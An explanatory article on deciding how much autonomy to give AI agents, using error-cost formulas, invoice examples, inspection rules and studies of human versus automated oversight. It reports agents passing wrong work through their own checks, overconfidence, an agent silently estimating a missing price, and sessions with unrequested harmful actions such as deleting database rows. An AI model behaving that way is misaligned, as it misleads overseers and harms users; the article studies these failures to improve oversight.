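# How much autonomy to give AI agents when errors may go unnoticed

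## What does it mean to match an agent's autonomy to a workflow?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Organisations now use agents for programming, customer service, accounts and general office work. A workflow is the series of tasks that gets a piece of work done, such as handling an invoice from arrival to payment. Matching an agent's autonomy to a workflow means deciding, for each task, whether the agent may finish it alone or a person checks the result first, based on what would happen if the agent got the task wrong.

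Suppose a company gives one agent two jobs. It posts a summary of each weekly meeting to the team, and at the end of each month it reads and pays suppliers' invoices. At both jobs, it makes a mistake in one of every fifty tasks. A bad summary might give the wrong date for a deadline. The people who read it were in the meeting, so one of them will probably notice the mistake and correct it with a one-line message. If nobody does, somebody hands in a draft a day late. A bad payment might send £40,000 to an account number on a forged invoice. Nobody in the company has much reason to look at that payment again. The real supplier will complain in a few weeks, but by then the money has probably gone.

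Most companies would let this agent write summaries alone but would want a person to review the payments, or at least the large ones. The agent's skill can't explain the difference, since it is the same in both jobs. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses nearly the same two tasks to show how tolerance of error varies between uses.

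### Errors, and errors that nobody catches

An undetected error is a mistake that nobody notices before it causes loss. The misdirected payment counts as undetected because it is noticed only when the supplier asks for its money, which is too late to prevent the loss.

An agent with a lower error rate can leave more errors undetected. Suppose agent A writes code changes and gets 5 in 100 wrong, but automated tests catch nearly all the bad ones. Agent B assigns expenses to tax categories and gets 1 in 100 wrong, but nobody checks its work. Over 1,000 tasks, A makes 50 errors, and the tests miss perhaps 2 of them. B makes 10, and all of them go undetected. A buyer who compared only accuracy would wrongly trust B, which leaves five times as many undetected errors as A.

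The harm from undetected errors depends on their severity as well as their number. Ten taxi fares in the wrong tax category may matter less than two faulty changes to a payment system. The harm also depends on what other work uses the result. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little.

A workflow's error tolerance is how much loss from undetected errors it can absorb and still be worth running, whichever agent does the work. For example, £500 a month in undetected losses is tolerable if an agent saves the company £3,000 a month, but is a reason to stop if it saves only £400.

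### Autonomy and action space

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides and acts without human direction or approval. People often run it together with action space, which is the set of actions an agent's tools and permissions allow, whatever its autonomy. IMDA separates the two with the example of a software-engineering agent:

- With a small action space and little autonomy, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any particular one.
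- With a small action space and more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything.
- With a large action space and little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.
- With a large action space and a lot of autonomy, it browses, writes code, tests it and releases it by itself.

A company that worries about its invoice agent can lower the agent's autonomy with an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person or an automated check allows the next action. Or it can shrink the action space, so that the agent can pay only accounts already on the supplier list, and only up to £1,000. Shrinking the action space often takes less work, because nobody has to approve the agent's actions.

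Definitions of autonomy differ slightly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By that definition, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy. IMDA also considers how tightly the agent's instructions constrain it, so an unwatched agent on a strict script would count as less autonomous. User involvement seems to matter more than strict instructions when errors may go undetected. A script limits what can go wrong, but an unwatched agent following one can still enter the same wrong figure a thousand times.

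### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the user does. To show that only the user's role has to change between levels, they keep the agent and the request the same throughout. The agent has a model that can operate a computer's graphical interface, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and an ordinary computer that it shares with the user. The request is for a study of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The table below shows their example alongside an invented one, the invoice job.

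| User's role | Feng and colleagues: a research report | Invented example: paying suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises on request and completes code. | A clerk works through the invoices and asks the agent to look up an order. |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent edit a plan and split the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. | Clerk and agent divide the invoices, and the clerk can take any of them back. |
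| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user comments but cannot take over. | The agent prepares the payments and asks the clerk how to treat disputed invoices. |
| 4. Approver | The agent stops only when something blocks it, such as a login screen, or when an action needs sign-off. | The agent pays, but stops at any new bank account and any sum over a limit. |
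| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. | The agent pays everything. The clerk can read the log or shut the agent down. |

The difference between a user who is a consultant and one who is an approver is easy to miss. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent has already picked a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to approve it. The user has much less say at level 4, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to stop users at that level from approving whatever they are shown.

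Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work, where a wrong action has serious consequences or someone is legally accountable for it, and level 4 for tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound over many steps with nobody to interrupt. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and for material so complex that a user who steps in makes the result worse.

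Under this guidance, the meeting summary could sit at level 4, or even 5, since it takes few steps and can't do much damage. The payments are harder to place because the stakes point to level 1, but a clerk who directs every step saves little time. Level 4 looks like a reasonable compromise, provided the list of points where the agent must stop is well chosen.

Some products already work this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found four, all browser agents, that ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. It also found that autonomy can vary a great deal within one product, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. An organisation therefore has to judge the level from the task and the settings rather than from the product's name.

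### Autonomy as a choice

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can run alone on simple, well-defined work.

Morris and colleagues tied autonomy more closely to capability in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, describes their levels of autonomy as rising with the generality of the AI. If autonomy simply comes with capability, a better model is enough reason to stop checking its work, but if autonomy is a choice, someone still has to decide after every upgrade how much to give the agent.

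Companies treat their own staff on the second principle. An employee may be perfectly able to do a job and still need a signature first, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, point out. They work at ExxonMobil, and they rate each agent system twice, once for what it can do and once for what it may do, with capability as the ceiling on permission. (Both of their scales also run from 1 to 5, but the levels are not those in the table above.) They describe two systems in use:

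- One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could pursue an open-ended goal by itself, which is level 4. The company holds it at level 3, where a person monitors the work and approves consequential actions, because a badly run repair job can corrupt the data that other systems rely on, or lower its quality silently.
- The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, which is level 3, but the company lets it only give advice, level 2. Nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and once a crew has installed the wrong equipment down a well, they cannot undo it.

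Both decisions depend more on what happens after the agent makes a mistake than on how often it makes one. The examples show that a company can, without much trouble, permit an agent to do less than it is capable of. But Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or losses for either system, so we can't tell whether the company chose the right levels of autonomy.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, provides some evidence on a larger scale. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth. If capability alone drove it, it should have jumped with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements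 all contributed. Anthropic acknowledges that length of work is a rough measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner.

Anthropic also had Claude score almost a million tool uses for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. These scores are a model's estimates, but they fit the idea that people grant autonomy partly according to what is at stake.

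The choice of autonomy level still depends partly on an agent's capability, which largely determines how often it errs. Capability also affects the result of the test that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes to support "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may run. The tester first runs the agent without human help and rates it level 5 if it passes. If it fails, the tester adds more and more help until it passes. The test therefore measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to capability, more than how much help its designers make it ask for.

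A bigger gap, for an organisation that has to choose among the five levels, is the lack of a procedure for doing so. Zheng and colleagues' complaint about this seems fair, though Feng and colleagues say they mean to describe the levels, not to prescribe one.

### Two older ways of choosing

Engineers faced this choice long before language models existed. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, places the five user roles in the tradition that began with that scale.

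Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a method for picking a level. They divide a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), each of which can have its own level of automation. The designer proposes a level and asks how it would affect the workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills of the people involved. The designer then asks how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and adjusts the level. For the invoices, this might mean that the agent reads and matches every invoice on its own, while a person decides whether to pay.

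Later researchers doubt how well such models predict behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree that the models may not describe what operators in complex systems do. That is a reason to use the method as a checklist, because the level of autonomy set on paper doesn't predict how carefully a tired clerk will read the fortieth approval of the afternoon.

Failure mode and effects analysis comes from reliability engineering, where engineers developed it in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. A team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and what each failure would do to the rest. In a common version the team then rates every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency of occurrence and for difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings:

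risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. With invented ratings, a wrong date in the meeting summary might score 2 × 4 × 3 = 24, and a wrong payment 8 × 4 × 8 = 256. The occurrence score is 4 in both cases because the agent makes the two errors equally often. If the company adds a check of bank details that lowers the detection score for payments from 8 to 2, the total for a wrong payment falls to 64, even though the agent itself has not improved.

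The method gives detection the same weight as frequency and severity, which the problem of undetected errors requires. But the scores are only ranks, and an 8 for severity need not be four times as bad as a 2. The product of the scores can therefore put failures in order, but it can't give a sum of money to compare with a clerk's wages. The method also leaves out the cost of checking.

### What the decision turns on

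Recent proposals for delegating work to AI use much the same ingredients. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes criticality, verifiability and reversibility among the characteristics of a task that matter. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, adds how well the AI has done on that specific type of task, and treats an agent as unproven on any type it has never performed. Put in terms that an organisation can measure or at least estimate, and later combine in a formula for expected cost, the quantities are these:

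- The error rate is the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong, on this kind of work and with this organisation's data.
- The detection probability is the chance that a given check finds an error that is present.
- The loss is what an error costs if nobody catches it in time.
- Reversibility is whether people can undo an action and its consequences, how fully and at what cost.
- The verification cost is the time and money that go into checking, whether or not there is an error to find. For an agent that slips once in fifty tasks, a company that checks everything spends 98% of this money on work that was already right.

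## When is an unchecked error cheap enough to accept?

An unchecked error is cheap enough to accept when checking for it would cost more, on average, than it would save. If the agent gets a task wrong with probability p, and an undetected error costs L on average, the expected loss without a check is pL.

A check costs c every time and finds an error that is present with probability φ. An error that it finds costs r to fix, and an error that it misses still costs L. So the expected cost with a check is

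c + p[φr + (1 − φ)L]

This is lower than pL, and the check therefore pays, when

c < pφ(L − r)

The right-hand side is the expected value of one check, which is the chance that there is an error and the check finds it, times the saving from fixing it early. The time the checker spends on false alarms is part of c.

L needs splitting up, because many errors that get past a check come to light later and do little damage. Let q be the chance that an error surfaces in time for a cheap fix, r′ the cost of that fix, and H the full harm if it doesn't surface in time. Then

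L = q·r′ + (1 − q)·H

For a payment, q depends partly on how long the bank can still recall the money.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent makes errors on 2% of the invoices it processes. Having a clerk check an invoice costs $3 and catches 80% of errors. Fixing an error costs $5 before payment and $20 if it surfaces soon after payment. An error that doesn't surface in time costs $5,000. These figures are invented. The table shows how the answer changes with q.

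| Chance of surfacing in time (q) | Average loss from an error (L) | Value of a check | Decision at $3 a check | Error rate at which checking breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $69.80 | $1.04 | Skip | 5.8% |
| 0.95 | $269 | $4.22 | Check | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | $2,510 | $40.08 | Check | 0.15% |

The agent is the same in every row. A company could easily have both regular suppliers who chase every late payment, who belong near the top of the table, and one-off suppliers, who belong near the bottom. If a better model halved the error rate to 1%, the company could drop the check in the middle row but would still need it in the bottom one.

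The share of errors a check catches matters as much as the agent's error rate, since the formula multiplies the two. If, at q = 0.95, the clerk starts approving nearly everything on sight and finds only 13.6% of errors, the check is worth $0.72 but still costs the company $3. Having the agent check itself is cheaper but may not find much either. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that agents almost always verify their work, yet many wrong results pass.

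Individual invoices also differ from the average. If H is roughly the invoice amount, then at q = 0.95 the check breaks even on an invoice of about $3,470. The company could let the agent pay smaller invoices alone and have the clerk check the rest, assuming the agent is equally reliable on both.

A company may also have to choose between two checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for that choice. The more expensive check is worth it when its extra cost is no more than the penalty for an error, multiplied by the chance of an error and by the extra share of errors the check catches. (The rule also adjusts for errors that a step introduces itself, which the checks in the paper's model can't catch.) Suppose phoning the supplier costs $10 and finds 95% of errors, which is $7 and 15 percentage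 points more than the clerk's check. At q = 0.5 the extra detection is worth $7.52, so the call is just worth making. At q = 0.95 it is worth $0.79, much less than the extra $7.

All of this assumes that the agent is doing the task. Whether a person could do it more cheaply by hand is a separate calculation.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers have used a version of this rule for decades to decide whether to inspect the parts they buy. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, compares the share of defective parts with a break-even ratio, k₁/k₂, where k₁ is the cost of inspecting a part and k₂ is the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product because a bad part got into it. Under his rule, the manufacturer inspects every part if the share of defects is above the ratio and none if it is below.

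Deming leaves the cost of replacing the bad part out of k₂, because the factory pays that either way. So k₂ corresponds to L − r, and his rule is the checking rule with a perfect check (φ = 1). The rule is all-or-none because every part is equally likely to be bad, so if one part is worth inspecting, they all are.

One of his examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only one or two in 10,000 were bad, and replacing a bad one later cost 100 times as much as a test. Testing would therefore have saved money only if more than 1 in 100 were bad. Instead, it lost the maker 29.6 cents per circuit, or $17.76 for a set with 60 circuits, almost a tenth of the set's manufacturing cost.

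Deming's banking example is closer to agents' work. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error further down the line cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 2,000, so Deming recommends checking everything. But he adds that a checker may find only half of the errors, or at best two in three. If the checker finds half (φ = 0.5), the break-even rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and at that rate a check saves on average only the 25 cents it costs. Deming doesn't include missed errors in his break-even calculation, but he does recommend a better check, in which two people do the calculation separately and a machine compares the results.

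The rule depends on the process being in "statistical control", meaning that the defect rate varies only by chance around a stable average. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, tested the rule on factory cases in 1985 and confirmed that it saved money. In several of these cases, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely, although Deming had hoped that factories would improve until they could stop inspecting everything.

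### Chow's rule for single cases

Deming's rule treats every item alike, so it ignores useful information if some cases are visibly harder than others. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of deciding it. As Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, the system should reject a case when the probability of its best answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

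*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. Escalation means handing a case to a person, and the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error)

This assumes the person gets the case right. If the check can miss errors, the threshold under the checking rule is 1 − c/[φ(L − r)], or 98.6% for the middle row of the table.

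Sorting cases by risk can bring a large gain. Suppose 90% of invoices are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are odd, with an error rate of 15.5%, which averages to the same 2% overall. At q = 0.95, checking all of 1,000 invoices leaves the company $1,224 better off than checking none. Checking only the 100 odd ones leaves it $2,974 better off than checking none, and takes a tenth of the clerk's time.

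The costs can also differ between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case. With the same figures, the agent would need to be about 84% sure to pay a $200 invoice on its own, and 99.85% sure to pay a $50,000 one.

But Chow's rule requires the true probability of an error. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of systems that can abstain, consider the rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates. Agents' estimates are often poor. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long tasks, agents reported 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found them most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the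 easiest. An agent that applies Chow's rule with such scores escalates too many easy cases and too few hard ones.

The scores still help to rank cases, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), but they need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities. So the invoice company could have people check a few thousand invoices, sort these by the agent's stated confidence, and set the threshold at the score below which more than 1.4% are wrong.

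Even a well-chosen confidence threshold may fail to flag a case unlike any the system has processed before. A model can be confident but wrong about these novel cases, which Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish from ambiguous ones. An invoice in an unfamiliar format probably deserves a check regardless of its confidence score.

### Cost asymmetry

A needless check costs the invoice company $3. At q = 0.5, letting a wrong payment through costs it $2,505 more than catching the error early. This difference is the cost asymmetry, and Deming's and Chow's thresholds are both ratios of two such costs. If an error costs twice as much as a person's time, under Chow's rule the agent escalates only when it is less than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 90% if an error costs ten times as much, and to 99.9% if it costs 1,000 times as much.

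The asymmetry also exists between the different answers an agent can give. If the agent wrongly refuses a genuine invoice, the supplier will almost certainly complain, and the harm may be a late fee. With q = 0.99 and H = $200, checking a refusal is worth 27 cents. If the agent wrongly approves a forged invoice, the forger won't complain. It therefore makes sense to let the agent refuse invoices without review, as long as suppliers can object, and to check its approvals. For a medical screening agent, the negative results would presumably need checking instead, since nobody questions a wrong "all clear".

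### Rare, ruinous losses

The rule uses averages, and an average can depend on an event the company has never seen. Suppose one invoice in 500,000 is a $2 million forgery that the agent would pay. That adds $4 to the expected loss on every invoice, and $3.20 to the value of a check that would catch 80% of such forgeries. The value of the check in the top row of the table rises from $1.04 to $4.24, which reverses the decision. But a company with 10,000 invoices a month has about an even chance of going three years without receiving one of these forgeries. If it estimates H from its own records, it will probably leave them out.

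Expected loss is the wrong measure if a $2 million loss would bankrupt the company. People pay more for house insurance than the expected cost of a fire, and a company should likewise pay more than $4 an invoice to avoid ruin. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* notes that Deming himself accepted inspecting everything in extreme situations, such as when safety was at risk.

More checking isn't always the answer, however. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a model of agents that act on stored information, shows that a fallible check is worth buying only for a middle range of stakes. Suppose a $3 check gives the right verdict 80% of the time, on good and bad payments alike, and that the alternative is for a person to arrange the payment from scratch for $50. With a 2% error rate, the agent should then:

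- pay without a check if a wrong payment would cost less than about $850;
- pay after a successful check if it would cost between $850 and $9,100;
- leave the payment to the person, without bothering to check, if it would cost more.

The upper limit exists because a payment that passes the check still has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, which is an expected loss of $50 on a $10,000 payment. For high-stakes payments, the company needs a much better check or a cap on what the agent can pay.

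### Errors that repeat

An agent with a 2% error rate could make 200 scattered mistakes among 10,000 invoices every month, or it could make none for 49 months and then misread all 10,000 in the next month because of a software update. At the costs in the top row of the table, both patterns average about $14,000 a month. But in the second, the full $698,000 falls in a single month, and that assumes the staff can handle 10,000 corrections.

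When an error repeats, checking everything is wasteful, because a handful of checks at the start of each batch would reveal the problem in time to correct the rest of the batch. A check is then worth much more than the formula gives, since the formula includes only the invoice being checked.

That works only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes. Deming's two clerks are a good check because two people working separately will rarely reach the same wrong figure, but two AI models may do so quite often. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents that ran on the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from several providers helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic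 and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a verifier that errs 2% of the time in ordinary cases, but up to 100% of the time when it shares a failure with the agents it checks. For the invoices, suppose a second model catches 98% of ordinary errors and none of the shared ones, and half the errors are shared. Its φ is then 0.49, and at q = 0.95 its check is worth $2.59, still far more than the ten cents it costs. But the shared half of the errors remains, and running the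 same model again won't find them.

Methods that don't use a language model seem a better second check. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, warns that shared errors could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It suggests mixing in deterministic programs as well as other models. A short program that checks the bank account on each invoice against the supplier list would do a similar job.

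Errors can also pass from one task to the next when an agent builds on its own earlier output. In Anand and Singh's model, if each step adds new errors 2% of the time and nobody checks, the share of corrupted work in a very long chain approaches 100%. If a check at each step finds 80% of inherited errors, the share settles at about 2.5%. They tested this only in simulations with independent errors, and they warn that such results don't automatically extend to correlated failures.

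### Losses that fall on other people

A company that applies the rule will naturally count only its own losses. In the top row of the table, a late correction costs the company $20, but the supplier may have gone a month without the money. If the delay costs the supplier $300 and an early check would have prevented it, the check is worth $5.79 to the two together but only $1.04 to the company. The company therefore skips a check that is worth making once the supplier's loss is counted.

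Some of these losses come back to the company as lost business, but they are hard to price. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, finds no fault in the logic of Deming's formula but points out that damage to reputation dominates the cost of letting a defect through and is hard to quantify. Deming admits much the same about dissatisfied customers. The company would be sensible to check how large H would have to be to change the decision. In the top row the threshold is about $17,300, so the company could ask whether losing a good supplier would cost it that much.

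Inside an organisation, checking an agent's output takes the worker's time, while the employer bears most of the loss from a missed error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the worker's interests separately from the institution's, and finds that small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker abruptly stop checking delegated work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies across the economy will face a similar incentive to deploy unverified work, because automation is getting cheaper faster than verification, and that hidden risks will build up as they do so.

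### When nobody knows the error rate

For a new agent, or an old one with a new model, p is a guess, and a clean record improves that guess less than it seems to. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, which initially assumes that every possible error rate is equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next case fails is then 1/(n + 2). An agent that has handled 200 invoices without an error still has an estimated error rate of about 0.5%. In the bottom row of the table, where checking breaks even at 0.15%, the agent would need almost 670 error-free invoices before the company could stop checking. These estimates also depend on the checks being thorough. If the clerk finds 13.6% of errors, a clean record is weak evidence that the agent made none.

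Deming insists that "inspect nothing" is not a rule for people who don't know their defect rate. Near the break-even point, where it hardly matters for cost, he would inspect everything just to gather information faster. For suppliers whose quality swings unpredictably he recommends rules by Joyce Orsini, which need only the two costs:

- If k₂ is at least 1,000 times k₁, inspect everything.
- If it is between 10 and 1,000 times k₁, test a sample of 200 from each lot, accept the rest if the sample has no defects, and inspect the rest if it has any.
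- If it is less than 10 times k₁, inspect nothing.

All three rows of the invoice table fall in the middle band. If 2% of a large batch were wrong, a clerk who finds 80% of errors would see none in a sample of 200 only about one time in 25. This leads to too much checking for the top row, where a 2% error rate is acceptable, but the extra checking seems worthwhile in the first weeks, when the agent's error rate could be 2% or 20%.

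### Why audits remain necessary

Once the company knows the figures and stops checking, it stops learning whether they still hold. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a summary of Deming's rule, explains that "no inspection" in a factory means inspecting just enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable. For an agent, the equivalent is a sampling audit, in which people check a selected share of finished work.

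Complaints are a poor substitute for checks, because they come only from errors that surface. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices a month without checks and makes 200 errors, of which a fraction q = 0.99 surface. The company receives complaints about 198 of them, and the other two cost $10,000 in total. Then a change in how suppliers receive their statements lowers q to 0.9. Complaints fall to 180, so the agent appears to have improved, but the 20 errors that don't surface now cost $100,000.

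Auditing 500 invoices a month would cost $1,500 at the clerk's usual rate, compared with $30,000 for checking them all. The audit should find about eight errors. If it regularly found 23 or more, the true error rate would have passed 5.8%, and the company should go back to checking every invoice. Choosing the invoices at random would help, as would keeping separate counts for each type of invoice and each version of the model. Deming similarly tells factories to keep separate records for each supplier.

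The audit is meant to detect change, and it adds little assurance about the invoices outside the sample. Baudin calculates that for a supplier with three defects per million parts, inspecting 260 of every 1,000 parts raises the chance that the rest are all good from 99.6% to 99.7%.

Auditing older work can also give an estimate of q. If the auditors look at payments from two months ago, they can count how many of the errors they find had already come to light. But at eight errors a month, they would find fewer than 100 in a year. About one of those would still be hidden if q were 0.99, and about five if it were 0.95. The company should check nothing if q is 0.99 and everything if it is 0.95, but it might need more than a year of audits to learn which is right.

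## Will anyone notice the error?

People may discover an error immediately when a check catches it, later when somebody compares records or complains, or never. In the formulas for the value of a check, φ is the share of errors that the check finds, and q is the share of the remaining errors that surface while they are still cheap to fix. Companies can easily overestimate both because unnoticed errors leave no record.

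### At once, later or never

Software tests reveal errors fastest. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, so if an agent's change breaks something the test covers, the programmer knows within seconds. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers an agent whose billing function they had arranged to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's balance. The function still passed the task's checks, which covered only basic functions. A programmer could have exposed the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

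Companies find many payment errors later, by reconciling their own records with the bank's. If an agent pays an invoice twice but records it once, the totals will differ at the end of the month. But a £40,000 payment on a forged invoice will reconcile, because the ledger and the bank statement both show it going to the same account. The company finds out only when the real supplier complains.

Some errors never lead to a complaint because the people affected don't find out about them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people ask a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. A family that bought the wrong tickets on this advice would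 probably never find out, because it wouldn't see what the other choice would have cost.

Before deploying an agent, an organisation can go through the errors it expects and ask who would notice each one, and when. If nobody would notice an error, q is close to zero and the organisation has to rely on its own checks.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers use automated tests far more than most people do, so code gives the best evidence of what tests miss. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes by AI agents. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real software issues. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (add it to the project's main code) without knowing which ones came from AI. They would have rejected about half of the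 changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged.

Half is too high an estimate of undetected errors, because the maintainers also rejected working code for bad style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Other rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke something else. The agents had only one attempt each, with no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

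Stricter tests give a lower figure. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 2,682 patches (proposed code changes) out of 14,446, or 18.6%, that pass the original tests but fail SWE-ABS, a strengthened set of tests for the same benchmark. Some of these patches are fine, though. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding evaluations that the tests that come with a code change can be too strict, because they were written to validate one particular solution. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that had failed the stronger tests and judged eight correct. In most of those cases, the test required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as a helper function's name. So a failed test doesn't prove that there is an error either, and someone has to spend time checking.

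### One dangerous command

Companies usually rely on a person's approval for whatever tests can't cover. Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands before running them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people do this.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

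The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table shows how the two overlap. Anthropic does not give the table's figures of 137 and 110, but they can be calculated from the figures it does give.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
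| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the automated check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. So the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

The testers also got worse with time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. For the invoice company, at q = 0.95, the same decline would cut the value of the clerk's $3 check from about 90 cents to 26 cents.

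Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval. Most commands are safe, so even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users also reject plans they simply don't like, so a rejection doesn't always mean they found an error. Still, the contrast suggests that users read plans more closely than commands, which fits the experiment.

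A second comparison uses real work sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, rates a 7. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

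Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The experiment was also artificial, because the testers had no project of their own to protect. A developer with a live database might well catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the automated check.

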